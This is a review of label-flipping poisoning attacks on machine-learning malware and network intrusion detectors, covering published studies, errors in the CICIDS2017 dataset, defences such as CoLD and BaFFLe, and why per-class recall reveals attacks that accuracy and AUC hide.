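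So few copies are enough because they are so alike that nearly every training example close to TikTok has the wrong label. A stricter false alarm limit gave some protection. At 0.1%, the linear SVM did not flag TikTok even with 1,000 copies. The neural network's results rose and fell without a clear pattern, and each figure appears to come from only ten runs.

The attack hardly affected detection of other apps. At a 1% false alarm rate, the boosted trees detected between 96.4% and 96.6% of malware, regardless of the number of copies. A single app is also too small a part of the benign class to change that class's recall, and hidden malware families pose the same problem.

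The experiment covered only one app, and the researchers made the copies by editing feature values instead of building real apps. Yang and colleagues targeted 30 benign and 30 malicious Windows programs. Their small edits to the files reversed the verdicts of 13 antivirus engines but left the features that detectors use largely intact. After training on the mislabelled files, eight detectors misclassified an average of 92.08% of the original programs. The attack used 0.06% of the training data per target and lowered average F1 on clean data by at most 0.15 percentage points.

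Yang and colleagues got benign programs enough detections on VirusTotal to cross common thresholds for malware. Their edits to malicious programs substantially reduced the number of detections, but they describe getting malware labelled benign only as a potential risk. An outsider may therefore find it easier to get a false malware label than a false benign one.

### A filter that compares neighbours

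Lan and colleagues also tested a defence that compares each training app's label with those of its k most similar apps and filters out apps that appear mislabelled. The filter lowered detection even when no training labels had been flipped. The table gives the detection rates for that case, in percent, at a 0.1% false alarm rate.

| Features and model | No filter | k = 3 | k = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
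| Drebin, linear SVM | 57.0 | 62.9 | 60.8 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 88.2 | 85.3 | 72.6 |
| Drebin, neural network | 51.9 | 58.8 | 57.0 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 58.9 | 35.3 | 12.1 |
| MalScan, random forest | 66.8 | 18.5 | 14.3 |

For the two random forests, the filter did more damage than the heaviest attack. Flipping 20% of the labels reduced the MalScan forest's detection rate to 56.2%, while filtering clean data with k = 3 reduced it to 18.5%. With 10% of labels flipped, filtering with k = 11 raised the neural network's detection rate by 20% but lowered the boosted trees' by the same amount.

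The filter also failed to protect TikTok at a 1% false alarm rate. With 100 mislabelled copies in the training data, the attack still succeeded in at least 90% of runs for every model. The copies were one another's nearest neighbours, so each copy's false label matched those of its neighbours. At a 0.1% false alarm rate and k = 11, the two random forests no longer flagged TikTok, but they also caught only about a tenth of malware.

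The filter might work better against an attack that uses fewer copies than the 100 in the published tests. With five copies, at most four of any copy's 11 nearest neighbours can be other copies, so correctly labelled apps could outvote them.

### Malware labelled as benign

An attacker can try to get malware past a detector by adding malware labelled as benign to its training data. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used existing tools to modify malicious Windows files so that detectors would miss them. They then labelled some of the modified files as benign and added them to the training data of new detectors. This combines label flipping with changes to the files themselves.

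The main measure was the evasion rate, the share of altered malicious files, all kept out of training, that the new detector classed as benign. It rose from 26.1% without poisoning to 92.8% when mislabelled altered files made up 0.5% of the training data.

This did not show in the F1 score on unaltered files, which was 0.9960 both before and after the attack. Even when mislabelled files made up 20% of the training data, the score was still 0.9913. The ordinary test set contained none of the altered files, so a detector could fail on nearly all of them without lowering its score.

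Košťál and Jureček also varied the share of added files that were mislabelled, which helps to separate the effect of the labels from that of the alterations. When at least 90% of the added files were labelled correctly, the evasion rate generally fell below 26.1%, so the files made the detector better at catching altered malware. Evasion rose significantly when 20% or more were mislabelled. The false labels therefore caused the harm, although the alterations probably made them more effective by giving the files common traits for the detector to learn. The altered files may have worked much like a backdoor, with traces of the modifying tools as the trigger.

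The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% may not be typical, because the dataset contained many similar files from only 17 malware families. Košťál and Jureček suspect the detector overfitted to them. When they tested the unpoisoned detector on a more varied collection, it caught only 27.5% of the malware. A detector trained on the varied collection had an evasion rate of 72.9% before any poisoning, so an attacker had much less to gain.

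### Flipping labels in every class

Two other studies changed only the labels, but in every class at once. *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2023) tested classifiers that separate malware from benign files. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (Bhargava and Stamp, 2025) tested classifiers that sort malware into families.

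| | Aryal and colleagues | Bhargava and Stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 216,352 Windows files, 65% of them malware | 8,054 Windows malware files in seven families, none benign |
| Models | 8 | 10 |
| Labels flipped in each class | 10% and 20% | 10% to 100% |
| Scores | Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 | Accuracy, precision, recall |

Aryal and colleagues report that flipping 10% of labels cut logistic regression's accuracy on test files from 92.3% to 83.3%, and flipping 20% cut it to 77.6%. They conclude that malware detectors are severely vulnerable, but there are two problems with that conclusion, based on their published scores.

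The first concerns recall, which the paper defines as the share of malware that a detector catches. If P is the precision for a class and R is its recall, the class's share of the test set must be

π = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

The unpoisoned random forest's accuracy of 83.65%, precision of 98.82% and recall of 54.12% imply that the positive class makes up 35% of the files. That matches the share of benign files, so the published recall must be for benign files. The forest therefore caught about 99.7% of malware and wrongly flagged 46% of benign files, although a reader would assume that it missed 46% of malware.

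The same formula suggests that the test labels were wrong too. Aryal and colleagues say that they poisoned only the training data, so the benign share of the test set should have stayed at 35%. But their scores imply a share of 38% at the lower flip rate for all eight models, and 41% at the higher rate for seven of the eight. Flipping 10% of the test labels in each class would give 0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 65%, or 38%, and flipping 20% would give 41%. If this is what happened, a detector that classified every file correctly would have scored only 90% at the lower rate and 80% at the higher, and the attack may have done much less damage than the paper reports.

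Bhargava and Stamp found that some models tolerated many flipped labels. Their SVM's accuracy hardly changed until they had flipped more than 60% of the labels, and it dropped sharply only after 70%. This is plausible if the wrong labels were spread evenly across the other six families, because an ideal classifier would then tolerate flips in up to 6/7, or 86%, of the labels.

Their scores would not show that a model had failed on a small family. The smallest, Harebot, had 53 files, or 0.7% of the total, and the four smallest together made up 3.1%. If the test set had the same mix, a model could fail on all four and lose at most 3.1 points of accuracy. Recall weighted by family size would not help, because it equals accuracy. An unweighted average would fall, but it would not show which families the model had failed on. The data had no benign files, so the study also couldn't measure false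 alarms or how much malware would pass as benign.

The studies' results also differ on which models are most robust. Aryal and colleagues describe random forests as robust, while Bhargava and Stamp found them the least robust. Lan and colleagues found boosted trees the most robust, but two of the three boosted models that Bhargava and Stamp tested did poorly. The experiments used different features, classes and flips, so a developer can't safely choose a model from any one of these rankings. Neither of the studies that flipped every class tested an attacker who relabels only malware as benign, which is the more direct way to get malware past a detector.

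## Mislabelled network traffic

A network intrusion detector looks for attacks in the traffic between computers. Like a malware detector, it has to find a few malicious items among many harmless ones, and often has to sort the attacks by type. In the data researchers use most, some attack types are thousands of times more common than others.

### From packets to labelled flows

Computers exchange data in small units called packets. Machine-learning detectors often classify flows, which are groups of packets that each represent roughly one conversation between two computers. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen explain how packets are grouped into flows in CICIDS2017, a widely used dataset that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity made by running attacks on a test network. Packets belong to the same flow if they share a pair of addresses,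 a pair of ports (numbers that direct traffic to particular programs) and a transport protocol. A flow ends when the connection closes or after 120 seconds.

A program then computes about 80 features for each flow, such as its duration, the number of packets sent and the average time between them. The classifier uses only these numbers, not the packets themselves.

The dataset's creators knew which computers launched each attack, which were its victims, and when it took place. They labelled flows by address and time, so any flow from an attacker to a victim during an attack received that attack's label, whatever it contained. This method can label millions of flows without anyone inspecting them, but one wrong address or time window can mislabel every flow in an attack, which amounts to a within-class flip rate (ρ) of 100%.

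Operators of real networks have no such list of attackers. *CoLD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for cleaning traffic labels. It attributes wrong labels to human error, attacks that imitate normal traffic, and older detectors that label new attacks as benign.

### Why floods and benign traffic dominate

The table gives the number of flows of each type in CICIDS2017 before and after Engelen and colleagues corrected the dataset. It also gives the recall of a random forest they trained on three quarters of each version and tested on the rest.

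| Traffic | Original flows | Corrected flows | Original recall | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2,271,326 | 1,823,964 | 99% | 99% |
| DoS Hulk | 230,124 | 158,469 | 99% | 99% |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 99% | 97% |
| DDoS | 128,022 | 95,123 | 99% | 100% |
| DoS GoldenEye | 10,293 | 7,567 | 99% | 99% |
| FTP password guessing | 7,934 | 3,973 | 99% | 100% |
| SSH password guessing | 5,898 | 2,980 | 98% | 99% |
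| DoS slowloris | 5,791 | 4,001 | 99% | 99% |
| DoS Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 1,742 | 99% | 99% |
| Bot | 1,956 | 738 | 45% | 99% |
| Web brute force | 1,507 | 151 | 85% | 91% |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 11% | 67% |
| Infiltration | 36 | 32 | 70% | 83% |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 7% | 0% |
| Heartbleed | 11 | 11 | 67% | 89% |

In the original version, 80% of the flows are benign. Two flood attacks, DoS Hulk and DDoS, account for 64% of the malicious flows, and port scans bring the total to 93%. Each new connection creates a flow, so floods, which try to overwhelm a server with requests, and port scans, which probe many ports, produce many flows. Heartbleed, which exploits a software bug to read a server's memory, needs only a few connections. The number of flows therefore depends on how an attack works and is a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

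The six rarest attacks together make up 0.15% of the original flows. If the test set has the same mix, a detector that misses all six loses at most 0.15 percentage points of accuracy. An attacker could relabel every bot flow as benign by flipping only 0.07% of the dataset's labels.

### Errors already in the labels

CICIDS2017 contains many wrong labels that were not caused by poisoning. Engelen and colleagues traced several of the errors to the program that builds the flows. It treated a connection as closed when one side signalled that it had finished sending, even if the other had not. The leftover packets became separate flows with the same label as the original. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset and carried no useful information about the attack. Some also caused the program to swap the source and destination of a later flow, so the labelling rule could mark an attack as benign.

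Other flows were labelled as attacks but contained no attack. For example, the machine controlling the botnet rejected about two thirds of the connections that infected computers attempted. Many web attack flows contained no data from the attacker. Engelen and colleagues relabelled such flows as "attempted" attacks and counted them as benign when training the random forest.

Their paper lists 447,362 attempted flows, but this is probably a mistake, because exactly that many benign flows disappeared when they repaired the fragments. The attack classes lost only about 9,100 flows between the repair and the final version, so they probably relabelled about that many.

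With the corrected data, the random forest's recall on bots rose from 45% to 99%. On the original data, the model had learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet traffic. Its overall accuracy was 0.99 on both versions. Bots made up so little of the data that a 54-percentage-point change in their recall could move accuracy by only about 0.04 percentage points. The correction changed the test set as well as the training set, so the rise in recall doesn't measure the effect of wrong training labels alone.

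Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) later reported, in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, previously undocumented mistakes in CICIDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, including mistakes in how the creators carried out and labelled the attacks. They released a rebuilt dataset along with the labelling rules. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* identified attacks that the creators had mislabelled, as well as duplicated and misordered packets. Researchers who flip labels in the original dataset are therefore adding errors to data that already has many, and they can't trust a test set drawn from it.

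### A large drop in accuracy

Mohammadian, Habibi Lashkari and Ghorbani, in *Evaluating Label Flipping Attack in Deep Learning-Based NIDS* (2023), report one of the most visible effects of label flipping on an intrusion detector. They trained a small neural network on the original versions of two datasets to sort flows into benign traffic and various attacks. They then changed between 10% and 70% of the labels in every class to some other class. With 70% flipped, accuracy fell from about 97% to 29% on both datasets.

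The damage appeared much earlier in average recall, which gives every class equal weight, than in accuracy. On CICIDS2017, with 20% of the traffic malicious, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy from 97.7% to 88.1% and average recall from 87.8% to 38.4%. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the same flip rate lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 88.7% and average recall from 81.6% to 46.5%.

Mohammadian and colleagues also varied the proportion of malicious traffic from 20% to 80%. With 10% of labels flipped on CICIDS2017, accuracy stayed between 87.8% and 88.6%, while average recall rose from 38.4% to 55.7% as malicious traffic became more common. They explain that the network learned the attacks better when it had more examples of them, but became somewhat worse at recognising benign traffic.

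The paper describes flipping only training labels, but its scores, like those in Aryal and colleagues' malware study, suggest that the test labels were flipped too. If a share ε of the test labels were wrong, a network that classified flows as well as before would score about (1 − ε) times its clean accuracy. The reported accuracy matches this at every flip rate. The table compares some of the reported scores for CICIDS2017 with the scores that wrong test labels alone would produce. The expected recall assumes a perfect classifier and flips spread evenly over 15 classes in the dataset's original proportions.

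| Labels flipped | Reported accuracy | Expected accuracy | Reported average recall | Expected average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1% | 87.9% | 38.4% | 33.4% |
| 40% | 58.5% | 58.6% | 22.8% | 19.8% |
| 70% | 29.2% | 29.3% | 14.4% | 12.5% |

Average recall would fall sharply because mislabelled benign flows would outnumber the real examples of a rare attack. In a test set of 100,000 flows, about 69 would be bots. If 10% of the labels were flipped, the flows labelled "bot" would include about 62 real bots and 714 other flows. A detector that classified every flow correctly would then appear to have a recall of 8% for bots.

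Wrong test labels could also explain why average recall rose with the share of malicious traffic. With 80% malicious traffic and 10% of labels flipped, they alone would give an average recall of about 48%, which is within the reported range of 38.4% to 55.7%. Memorised training errors are a less likely explanation, because a network that copied wrong labels at random would have lost roughly a tenth of both its accuracy and its average recall at the lowest flip rate.

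The drop to 29% is weak evidence of how badly the detector performed. An ideal classifier would tolerate evenly spread flips in up to 14/15 (93%) of the labels, so the network may have lost far less accuracy than the published scores suggest.

Mohammadian and colleagues summarise two earlier, more selective attacks on traffic classifiers. One slightly altered the duration, byte counts and packet counts of botnet flows before relabelling them as benign, so it changed features as well as labels. The other flipped the labels of the flows closest to a support vector machine's boundary. Both substantially reduced the classifiers' scores.

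### When several organisations train one detector

Organisations can use federated learning to train a shared detector without showing one another their traffic. Busnel and Lavaur (2025), in *Federated Learning and Network Security*, explain that a malicious participant might try to get certain attacks past the detector, or to cause so many false alarms that analysts stop paying attention. The server can't easily test the participants' updates, because each organisation sees different traffic and the server has no representative sample of it. Participants can instead test one another's updates on their own data.

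Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2024), in *Systematic Analysis of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, tested label flipping on federated intrusion detectors across a range of settings and found that it could significantly harm the detectors, especially when the attack was targeted. In an expanded study, *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel, 2025), the effects ranged from severe to greatly reduced, depending on the dataset and on hyperparameters, the training settings that a developer chooses. Attacks were also harder to counter when participants held different kinds of data.

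A defence may therefore work in one configuration and fail in another, or look effective only because the attack was already weak in the configuration tested. Lavaur and colleagues recommend ways to evaluate federated detectors. They also provide a method and tools for repeating their tests with other models and datasets, so that researchers can compare defences under the same conditions.

Attackers can also concentrate the damage in classes they choose. Elmahfoud, El Hajla and colleagues studied an intrusion detector for networks of household and industrial devices in *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT* (2025). In hierarchical federated learning, intermediate servers combine updates from groups of participants before passing them on. Even a small number of malicious participants reduced accuracy by 10.53% from its original 95%, and most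 of the damage was in the classes they attacked. The result also depended on how often they were available for training. A defence that identified all the malicious participants kept accuracy at 95%.

If that fall in accuracy came entirely from the attacked classes, they must have made up at least 10% of the test set, since errors on a class can't lower overall accuracy by more than its share of the test set.

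Other experiments found little effect on the shared model. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on CICIDS2017 with three participants, each holding different types of attack. When one participant flipped 60% of its labels, the accuracy of its local model fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the shared detector's accuracy stayed stable. The server combined the participants' decision trees into one forest instead of averaging model parameters, so the honest participants' trees could outvote the poisoned ones. The result may not apply to the more common averaging method, which Muallem and colleagues plan to test.

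*Federated Learning Under Attack* (2025) also found that label flipping did not significantly affect the server's accuracy, and describes the attack as easy for the server to detect. Neither accuracy result rules out that the classifier failed on a rare class.

### Removing suspect labels

Yang and colleagues designed CoLD to find and remove mislabelled flows before training the final classifier. They tested it on CICIDS2017 and MALTLS-22, a collection of encrypted traffic with benign flows and 22 types of malicious traffic. They flipped training labels but left the test labels unchanged, so their scores don't have the problem that probably affected Mohammadian and colleagues' results.

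They used two patterns of flips:

- Under symmetric noise, they flipped the same share of labels in benign and malicious traffic. Benign flows received various attack labels, and malicious flows were relabelled as benign.
- Under asymmetric noise, they relabelled a share of every malicious class as benign and left the benign labels alone. This imitates an attacker who wants malicious traffic to pass as normal.

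Both patterns move all the flipped labels from an attack class to a single wrong class. An ideal classifier would therefore stop predicting the attack once more than half of its labels were flipped, even under the noise called "symmetric". If the flipped labels had been spread evenly across the other eight classes in this version of CICIDS2017, the threshold would have been 89%.

CoLD starts by looking for structure in the traffic without using its labels. It puts correlated features next to each other and splits the features into overlapping subsets. It then trains a neural network to produce similar representations from different subsets of the same flow, and to reconstruct the whole flow from each subset. During training, it replaces some feature values with values from other flows, which makes the network less dependent on any one feature.

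Next, a statistical model called a Gaussian mixture assigns the representation of each subset to one of K clusters, where K is the number of traffic classes. CoLD compares these assignments with the recorded label and computes

divergence = (subsets that disagree with the label) / (all subsets)

A flow labelled "benign" has a divergence of 1/4 if three of its four subsets look benign and one looks like a flood attack. CoLD removes this flow because it keeps only flows with a divergence of zero. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the rest.

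The table compares CoLD with two other methods on CICIDS2017. ACID is an intrusion detector not designed for wrong labels, and MCRe is an earlier method that removes suspect flows by measuring distances between them. The scores are macro-F1 percentages averaged over three runs.

| Noise | Labels flipped | ACID | MCRe | CoLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| Symmetric | 20% | 97.0 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
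| Symmetric | 40% | 88.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Symmetric | 60% | 5.6 | 96.1 | 97.8 |
| Symmetric | 80% | not reported | 91.0 | 95.2 |
| Asymmetric | 20% | 98.1 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| Asymmetric | 40% | 89.0 | 93.7 | 98.3 |
| Asymmetric | 60% | 5.7 | 83.3 | 95.4 |
| Asymmetric | 80% | not reported | 84.6 | 93.5 |

ACID's collapse between 40% and 60% fits the predicted tipping point. At 60%, it was apparently classifying almost everything as benign. Benign traffic made up 32.5% of this dataset, so a detector that labelled everything benign would have an F1 of 49% for that class and zero for the other eight. Its macro-F1 would be 5.5%, almost exactly ACID's score.

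CoLD's advantage was clearest when many labels were flipped, all to "benign". At lower rates, simpler methods did just as well. With 20% symmetric noise, Co-Teaching+, which trains two networks that choose examples for each other, scored 99.4% and CoLD 99.3%. On the more difficult MALTLS-22, CoLD scored 93.0% on clean data. With symmetric noise, its score fell to 88.8% at a 60% noise rate and 87.0% at 80%. With asymmetric noise, it fell to 86.5% and 84.0% at the same rates.

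CoLD can work even when most of an attack's labels are wrong because it also uses how flows group together. This requires each class to form a recognisable cluster, which a rare attack that closely resembles normal traffic may not do. On MALTLS-22 with 40% symmetric noise, CoLD's score ranged from 82.1% to 91.8% depending on the number of subsets and how much they overlapped. The main result used the best combination, which a developer without trusted labels would struggle to find.

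Yang and colleagues also added CoLD to Flash and Argus, two systems that detect intrusions from company computer logs. The scores come from an existing dataset of logs, OpTC, although the paper calls this a deployment in an enterprise network. With 40% of labels flipped, CoLD raised F1 by 5 to 6 points under symmetric noise and by 7 to 9 points under asymmetric noise. With 10% flipped, it raised F1 by 0.2 to 2.3 points.

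### One missed attack or a general decline

The CoLD experiments on CICIDS2017 did not test whether the method protects the rarest attacks, because the researchers excluded every class with fewer than 1,000 flows. They also reduced the most common classes so that a detector could not score well by calling everything benign. By Engelen and colleagues' corrected counts, the cutoff would remove bots, infiltration, Heartbleed and all three web attacks, leaving nine classes, the number Yang and colleagues report.

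Even among the remaining classes, macro-F1 can fall by the same amount whether one class fails or all of them decline slightly. On MALTLS-22, 60% symmetric noise lowered CoLD's macro-F1 by 4.2 points. Either a fall of about 4 points in every class or a fall from 97% to zero in one of the 23 classes would produce this drop.

The average recall that Mohammadian and colleagues report has the same limitation. Even if their test labels had been correct, a 49-point fall in the average over 15 classes could mean that about half of the classes had failed completely or that recall had roughly halved in most of them. They also flipped labels in every class, so their results cannot show what would happen to one attack class if only its labels were flipped.

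Elmahfoud and colleagues traced most of the loss to the classes under attack. Tolpegin and colleagues had already measured class recall alongside overall accuracy in their early experiments with images. For intrusion detection, Engelen and colleagues' results for each attack show most clearly why class recall matters, even though nobody had poisoned the data. Their random forest had the same accuracy before and after the data was corrected, but its recall more than doubled for bots and fell to zero for SQL injection. The SQL injection score is very uncertain because that class had only three test flows.

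## Measuring each class separately

Developers can look for label flipping by measuring recall for each class, as Engelen and colleagues did, and comparing the results with those of an earlier, trusted model.

Security researchers often don't measure each class separately. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences and found unsuitable performance measures in more than half. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) tells researchers to read that review before designing an experiment. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) asks researchers to report recall for every class, averages that give each class equal weight, and the number of items or attack campaigns behind each figure.

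### The procedure

1. Build a trusted test set, and don't use it to train the model or choose its settings and alarm threshold.
2. Choose a reference model, trained before the suspect labels arrived or on labels that someone has checked.
3. Run the reference model and the new model on the same test items and lay out a full confusion matrix for each.
4. Compare recall and precision class by class, and flag any fall too large to be chance.
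5. For each flagged class, find out which class the model now assigns the lost items to.

Arp and colleagues warn against dropping test items with uncertain labels, because the remaining items no longer represent the real problem. Network traffic needs extra care because one attack can produce thousands of similar flows. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, the model can score well by recognising near-copies. With a random split of CICIDS2017, Campos got an F1 score of 0.997 for telling attacks from benign traffic. When each test used attack campaigns the model had never seen, the best score was 0.596.

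The last step helps distinguish label flipping from a general decline. If an attacker relabels one class as another, most of the lost items should end up in the target class. But errors can also flow into one class without an attack. On UNSW-NB15, another network traffic dataset, Campos's models classified many denial-of-service and shellcode flows as "exploits", although nobody had flipped labels for the experiment. The evidence of an attack is therefore an increase in such errors over the reference model, but the developer still has to rule out innocent causes.

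*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) automates a similar comparison for federated learning. After each round, the server sends the updated model and a series of earlier accepted models to ten randomly chosen participants, who test them on their own data. For each class, a participant measures changes in how often the model misclassifies items of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other items to it. The participant votes to reject the update if these changes look unusual compared with those between earlier models. The server discards the update if enough participants vote to reject it.

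In a test on handwritten characters, an attacker made the model misclassify an entire class. When participants compared the update with the last 20 or so accepted models, they caught every attack and rejected no honest updates. When they compared it with only about ten, they missed every attack. With the longer history, a server that relied only on its own data also caught the attacks, but its false alarm rate rose from zero to 17.9% as its share of the data shrank from 1% to about 0.1%.

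These attacks were abrupt, because a single malicious update tried to replace the whole shared model. A slower attack might change too little in any one round to stand out, so developers should also compare each new model with a fixed older one. *BaFFLe* also measures errors as a share of all test items, which makes frequent errors on a rare class look small. Dividing each class's errors by the number of test items in that class avoids this.

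### One matrix before and after

Suppose an attacker has relabelled bot traffic as benign in an intrusion detector's training data, and the detector is tested on 10,000 trusted flows. Each table cell gives the reference model's count, followed by the new model's count where it differs.

| True class | Predicted benign | Predicted flood | Predicted scan | Predicted bot | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
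| Benign (8,000) | 7,920 → 7,938 | 40 | 20 | 20 → 2 | 99.0% → 99.2% |
| Flood (1,400) | 28 | 1,372 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Scan (400) | 16 | 4 | 380 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Bot (200) | 18 → 178 | 0 | 2 | 180 → 20 | 90.0% → 10.0% |
| Precision | 99.2% → 97.3% | 96.9% | 94.5% | 90.0% → 90.9% | |

The detector now misses 160 bots that it used to catch, and it classifies all 160 as benign. This is the pattern that source-to-target flipping should produce.

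Precision for bots rises slightly because the new model labels only 22 flows as bots, and 20 of those labels are right. A developer who tracked only bot precision would think the detector had improved. The missed bots lower precision for the benign class by only two points because that class is so large.

### Summary scores on the same matrix

Developers often want one number instead of a matrix. The usual choices react very differently to this attack.

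| Score | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 98.5% | 97.1% | −1.4 points |
| Weighted F1 | 98.5% | 96.4% | −2.1 points |
| Matthews correlation, all classes | 0.956 | 0.912 | −0.044 |
| Macro-F1, average of the class F1 scores | 95.3% | 77.1% | −18.2 points |
| Macro-F1, from average precision and recall | 95.3% | 84.1% | −11.2 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 95.5% | 75.6% | −19.9 points |
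| Geometric mean of recalls | 95.4% | 55.1% | −40.3 points |
| Worst-class recall | 90.0% | 10.0% | −80.0 points |

ROC AUC is missing from the table because it depends on the scores behind the predictions, which a confusion matrix doesn't contain.

Weighted F1 averages the class F1 scores in proportion to class size, so it hides the failure of a rare class almost as much as accuracy does. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy, and showed that an extra error can sometimes raise the weighted score.

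The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely predictions and true classes agree. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) recommends it for problems with two classes, where a high score requires good results in all four cells of the confusion matrix. The version for more than two classes mostly reflects the common classes, which is why it falls so little here. If the developer treats the problem as bots against everything else, MCC falls from 0.90 to 0.30.

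Researchers use the name "macro-F1" for two scores. One is the average of the classes' F1 scores. The other averages precision and recall across the classes, then computes F1 from those averages. The two scores agree before the attack but differ by seven points after it. Opitz checked 42 papers describing shared language-processing tasks and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their main score, so readers often can't tell which version a paper uses.

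Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the class recalls. It falls sharply when a model misses a class but may barely change when false alarms increase. If the reference model labelled 80 benign flows as bots instead of 20, precision for bots would fall from 90% to 69%, while balanced accuracy would fall by only 0.2 points.

Precision also matters when judging improvements. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, one of Campos's multiclass models detected 0.2% of distributed flood attacks. A separate model for that attack detected 68.4%, but about half of its alarms were false.

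### Averages over many classes

Averaging the classes equally works well when there are only a few. Suppose that there are K classes and that one of them falls from a recall of R to zero, while the others stay the same. Balanced accuracy then falls by R/K:

| Number of classes (K) | Fall in balanced accuracy when one class drops from 90% to zero |
|---|---|
| 4 | 22.5 points |
| 10 | 9 points |
| 100 | 0.9 points |
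| 1,000 | 0.09 points |

With 100 classes, a developer could easily mistake the complete failure of one for ordinary variation in balanced accuracy. When every class has the same number of test items, as in Tolpegin and colleagues' tests, balanced accuracy equals overall accuracy and so adds no information.

In Campos's tests on UNSW-NB15, a random forest had a weighted recall, which equals accuracy, of 80.5% but a balanced accuracy of 38.2%. A developer can infer from the gap that the model does badly on rare classes, but only the confusion matrix showed that it was consistently right on just two of the ten classes, benign traffic and a group of attacks called "generic".

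Opitz suggests reporting each class's recall when there are few classes, and the spread between classes when there are many. If 100 classes all have 90% recall and one drops to zero, the average recall falls by 0.9 points, but the standard deviation across classes rises from zero to 9 points. The geometric mean is less reliable here. It drops to zero if any class has no correct predictions, but it would fall by only 2 points in this example if the failing class kept 10% recall.

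Worst-class recall is the score most sensitive to label flipping, whatever the number of classes, but it is also the noisiest. If 15 classes all have a true recall of 90% and 39 test items each, the lowest measured recall will usually be about 82%. A developer should therefore compare each class's recall with its own past result instead of setting one minimum for all classes.

### Why AUC can stay flat

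The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a detector ranks items. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Researchers like AUC because it doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, but for the same reason it can fail to reveal label flipping.

Menon and colleagues showed that randomly flipping labels within a class doesn't change how items rank by probability. A detector that learns the new probabilities perfectly therefore keeps the same AUC, even though fewer of its scores reach the old threshold.

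Take four malicious and four benign items and an attack with ρ = 0.4, which multiplies every score by 0.6:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of malicious items | 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.57, 0.48, 0.42, 0.36 |
| Scores of benign items | 0.65, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.39, 0.18, 0.06, 0.03 |
| Pairs in the right order (AUC) | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Malicious items above 0.50 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
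| Benign items above 0.50 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

In the earlier example of two well-separated bell curves, flipping half of the source class's labels cut the ideal classifier's recall from 97.7% to zero, but its AUC would have stayed at 99.8%.

The bot detector could have the same problem. The reference model catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 0.20% of other flows, while the new model catches 10% and wrongly flags 0.02%. Both results could lie on the same ROC curve, in which case the AUC would be unchanged.

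Arp and colleagues give another reason to be careful with ROC curves. If benign items outnumber malicious ones by 100 to 1, a detector that catches 99% of attacks with a 1% false alarm rate raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. They recommend precision-recall curves, which show this imbalance. But those curves also depend only on how the detector ranks items, so they are no better than AUC at revealing that all its scores have shrunk.

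In practice, AUC usually falls a little, because real models learn from limited data. Menon and colleagues trained small neural networks on randomly flipped labels and tested them on correct ones, repeating each test 100 times. On Spambase, an email dataset, AUC was 97.5% with clean labels and 97.3% with 10% of the positive labels flipped. It was 95.1% when they flipped 20% of the positive labels and 40% of the negative ones.

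### When resetting the threshold works

If the attack preserves the ranking, the developer can recover the lost detections by lowering the threshold. In the example with eight items, the corrected threshold of (1 − ρ)/2 is 0.30, which again catches all four malicious items and wrongly flags one benign item.

One option for a developer who doesn't know ρ is to choose the cutoff on trusted examples, for instance by restoring the old false alarm rate. These examples must be separate from the final test set, because Arp and colleagues found that tuning thresholds on test data makes results look better than they are.

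The other option needs no trusted labels. Menon and colleagues proved that a developer can minimise balanced error, the average of the two classes' error rates, by setting the cutoff at the share of training examples labelled malicious. This works even when some of those labels are wrong. On Spambase, balanced error was 6.9% with clean labels, 7.1% with 10% of the positive labels flipped, and 10.5% under the heavier noise.

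That method suits developers who care equally about the two error rates. If 2% of training examples are malicious, the cutoff will be 0.02 or lower, which would probably cause far too many false alarms for a working detector. Menon and colleagues give strong evidence that balanced error is essentially the only such measure that developers can optimise without knowing how many labels are wrong.

Resetting the threshold fails when the flips change the ranking. Suppose an attacker flips 62.5% of the labels in one group of malicious items. Items in that group with a true probability of 0.95 now score 0.36, below untouched items with a true probability of 0.40. No single threshold can restore the right order. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates the best possible balanced error and AUC from imperfect labels. It excludes flips that depend arbitrarily on the individual item for a similar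 reason, since recovering the true probabilities would take extra assumptions.

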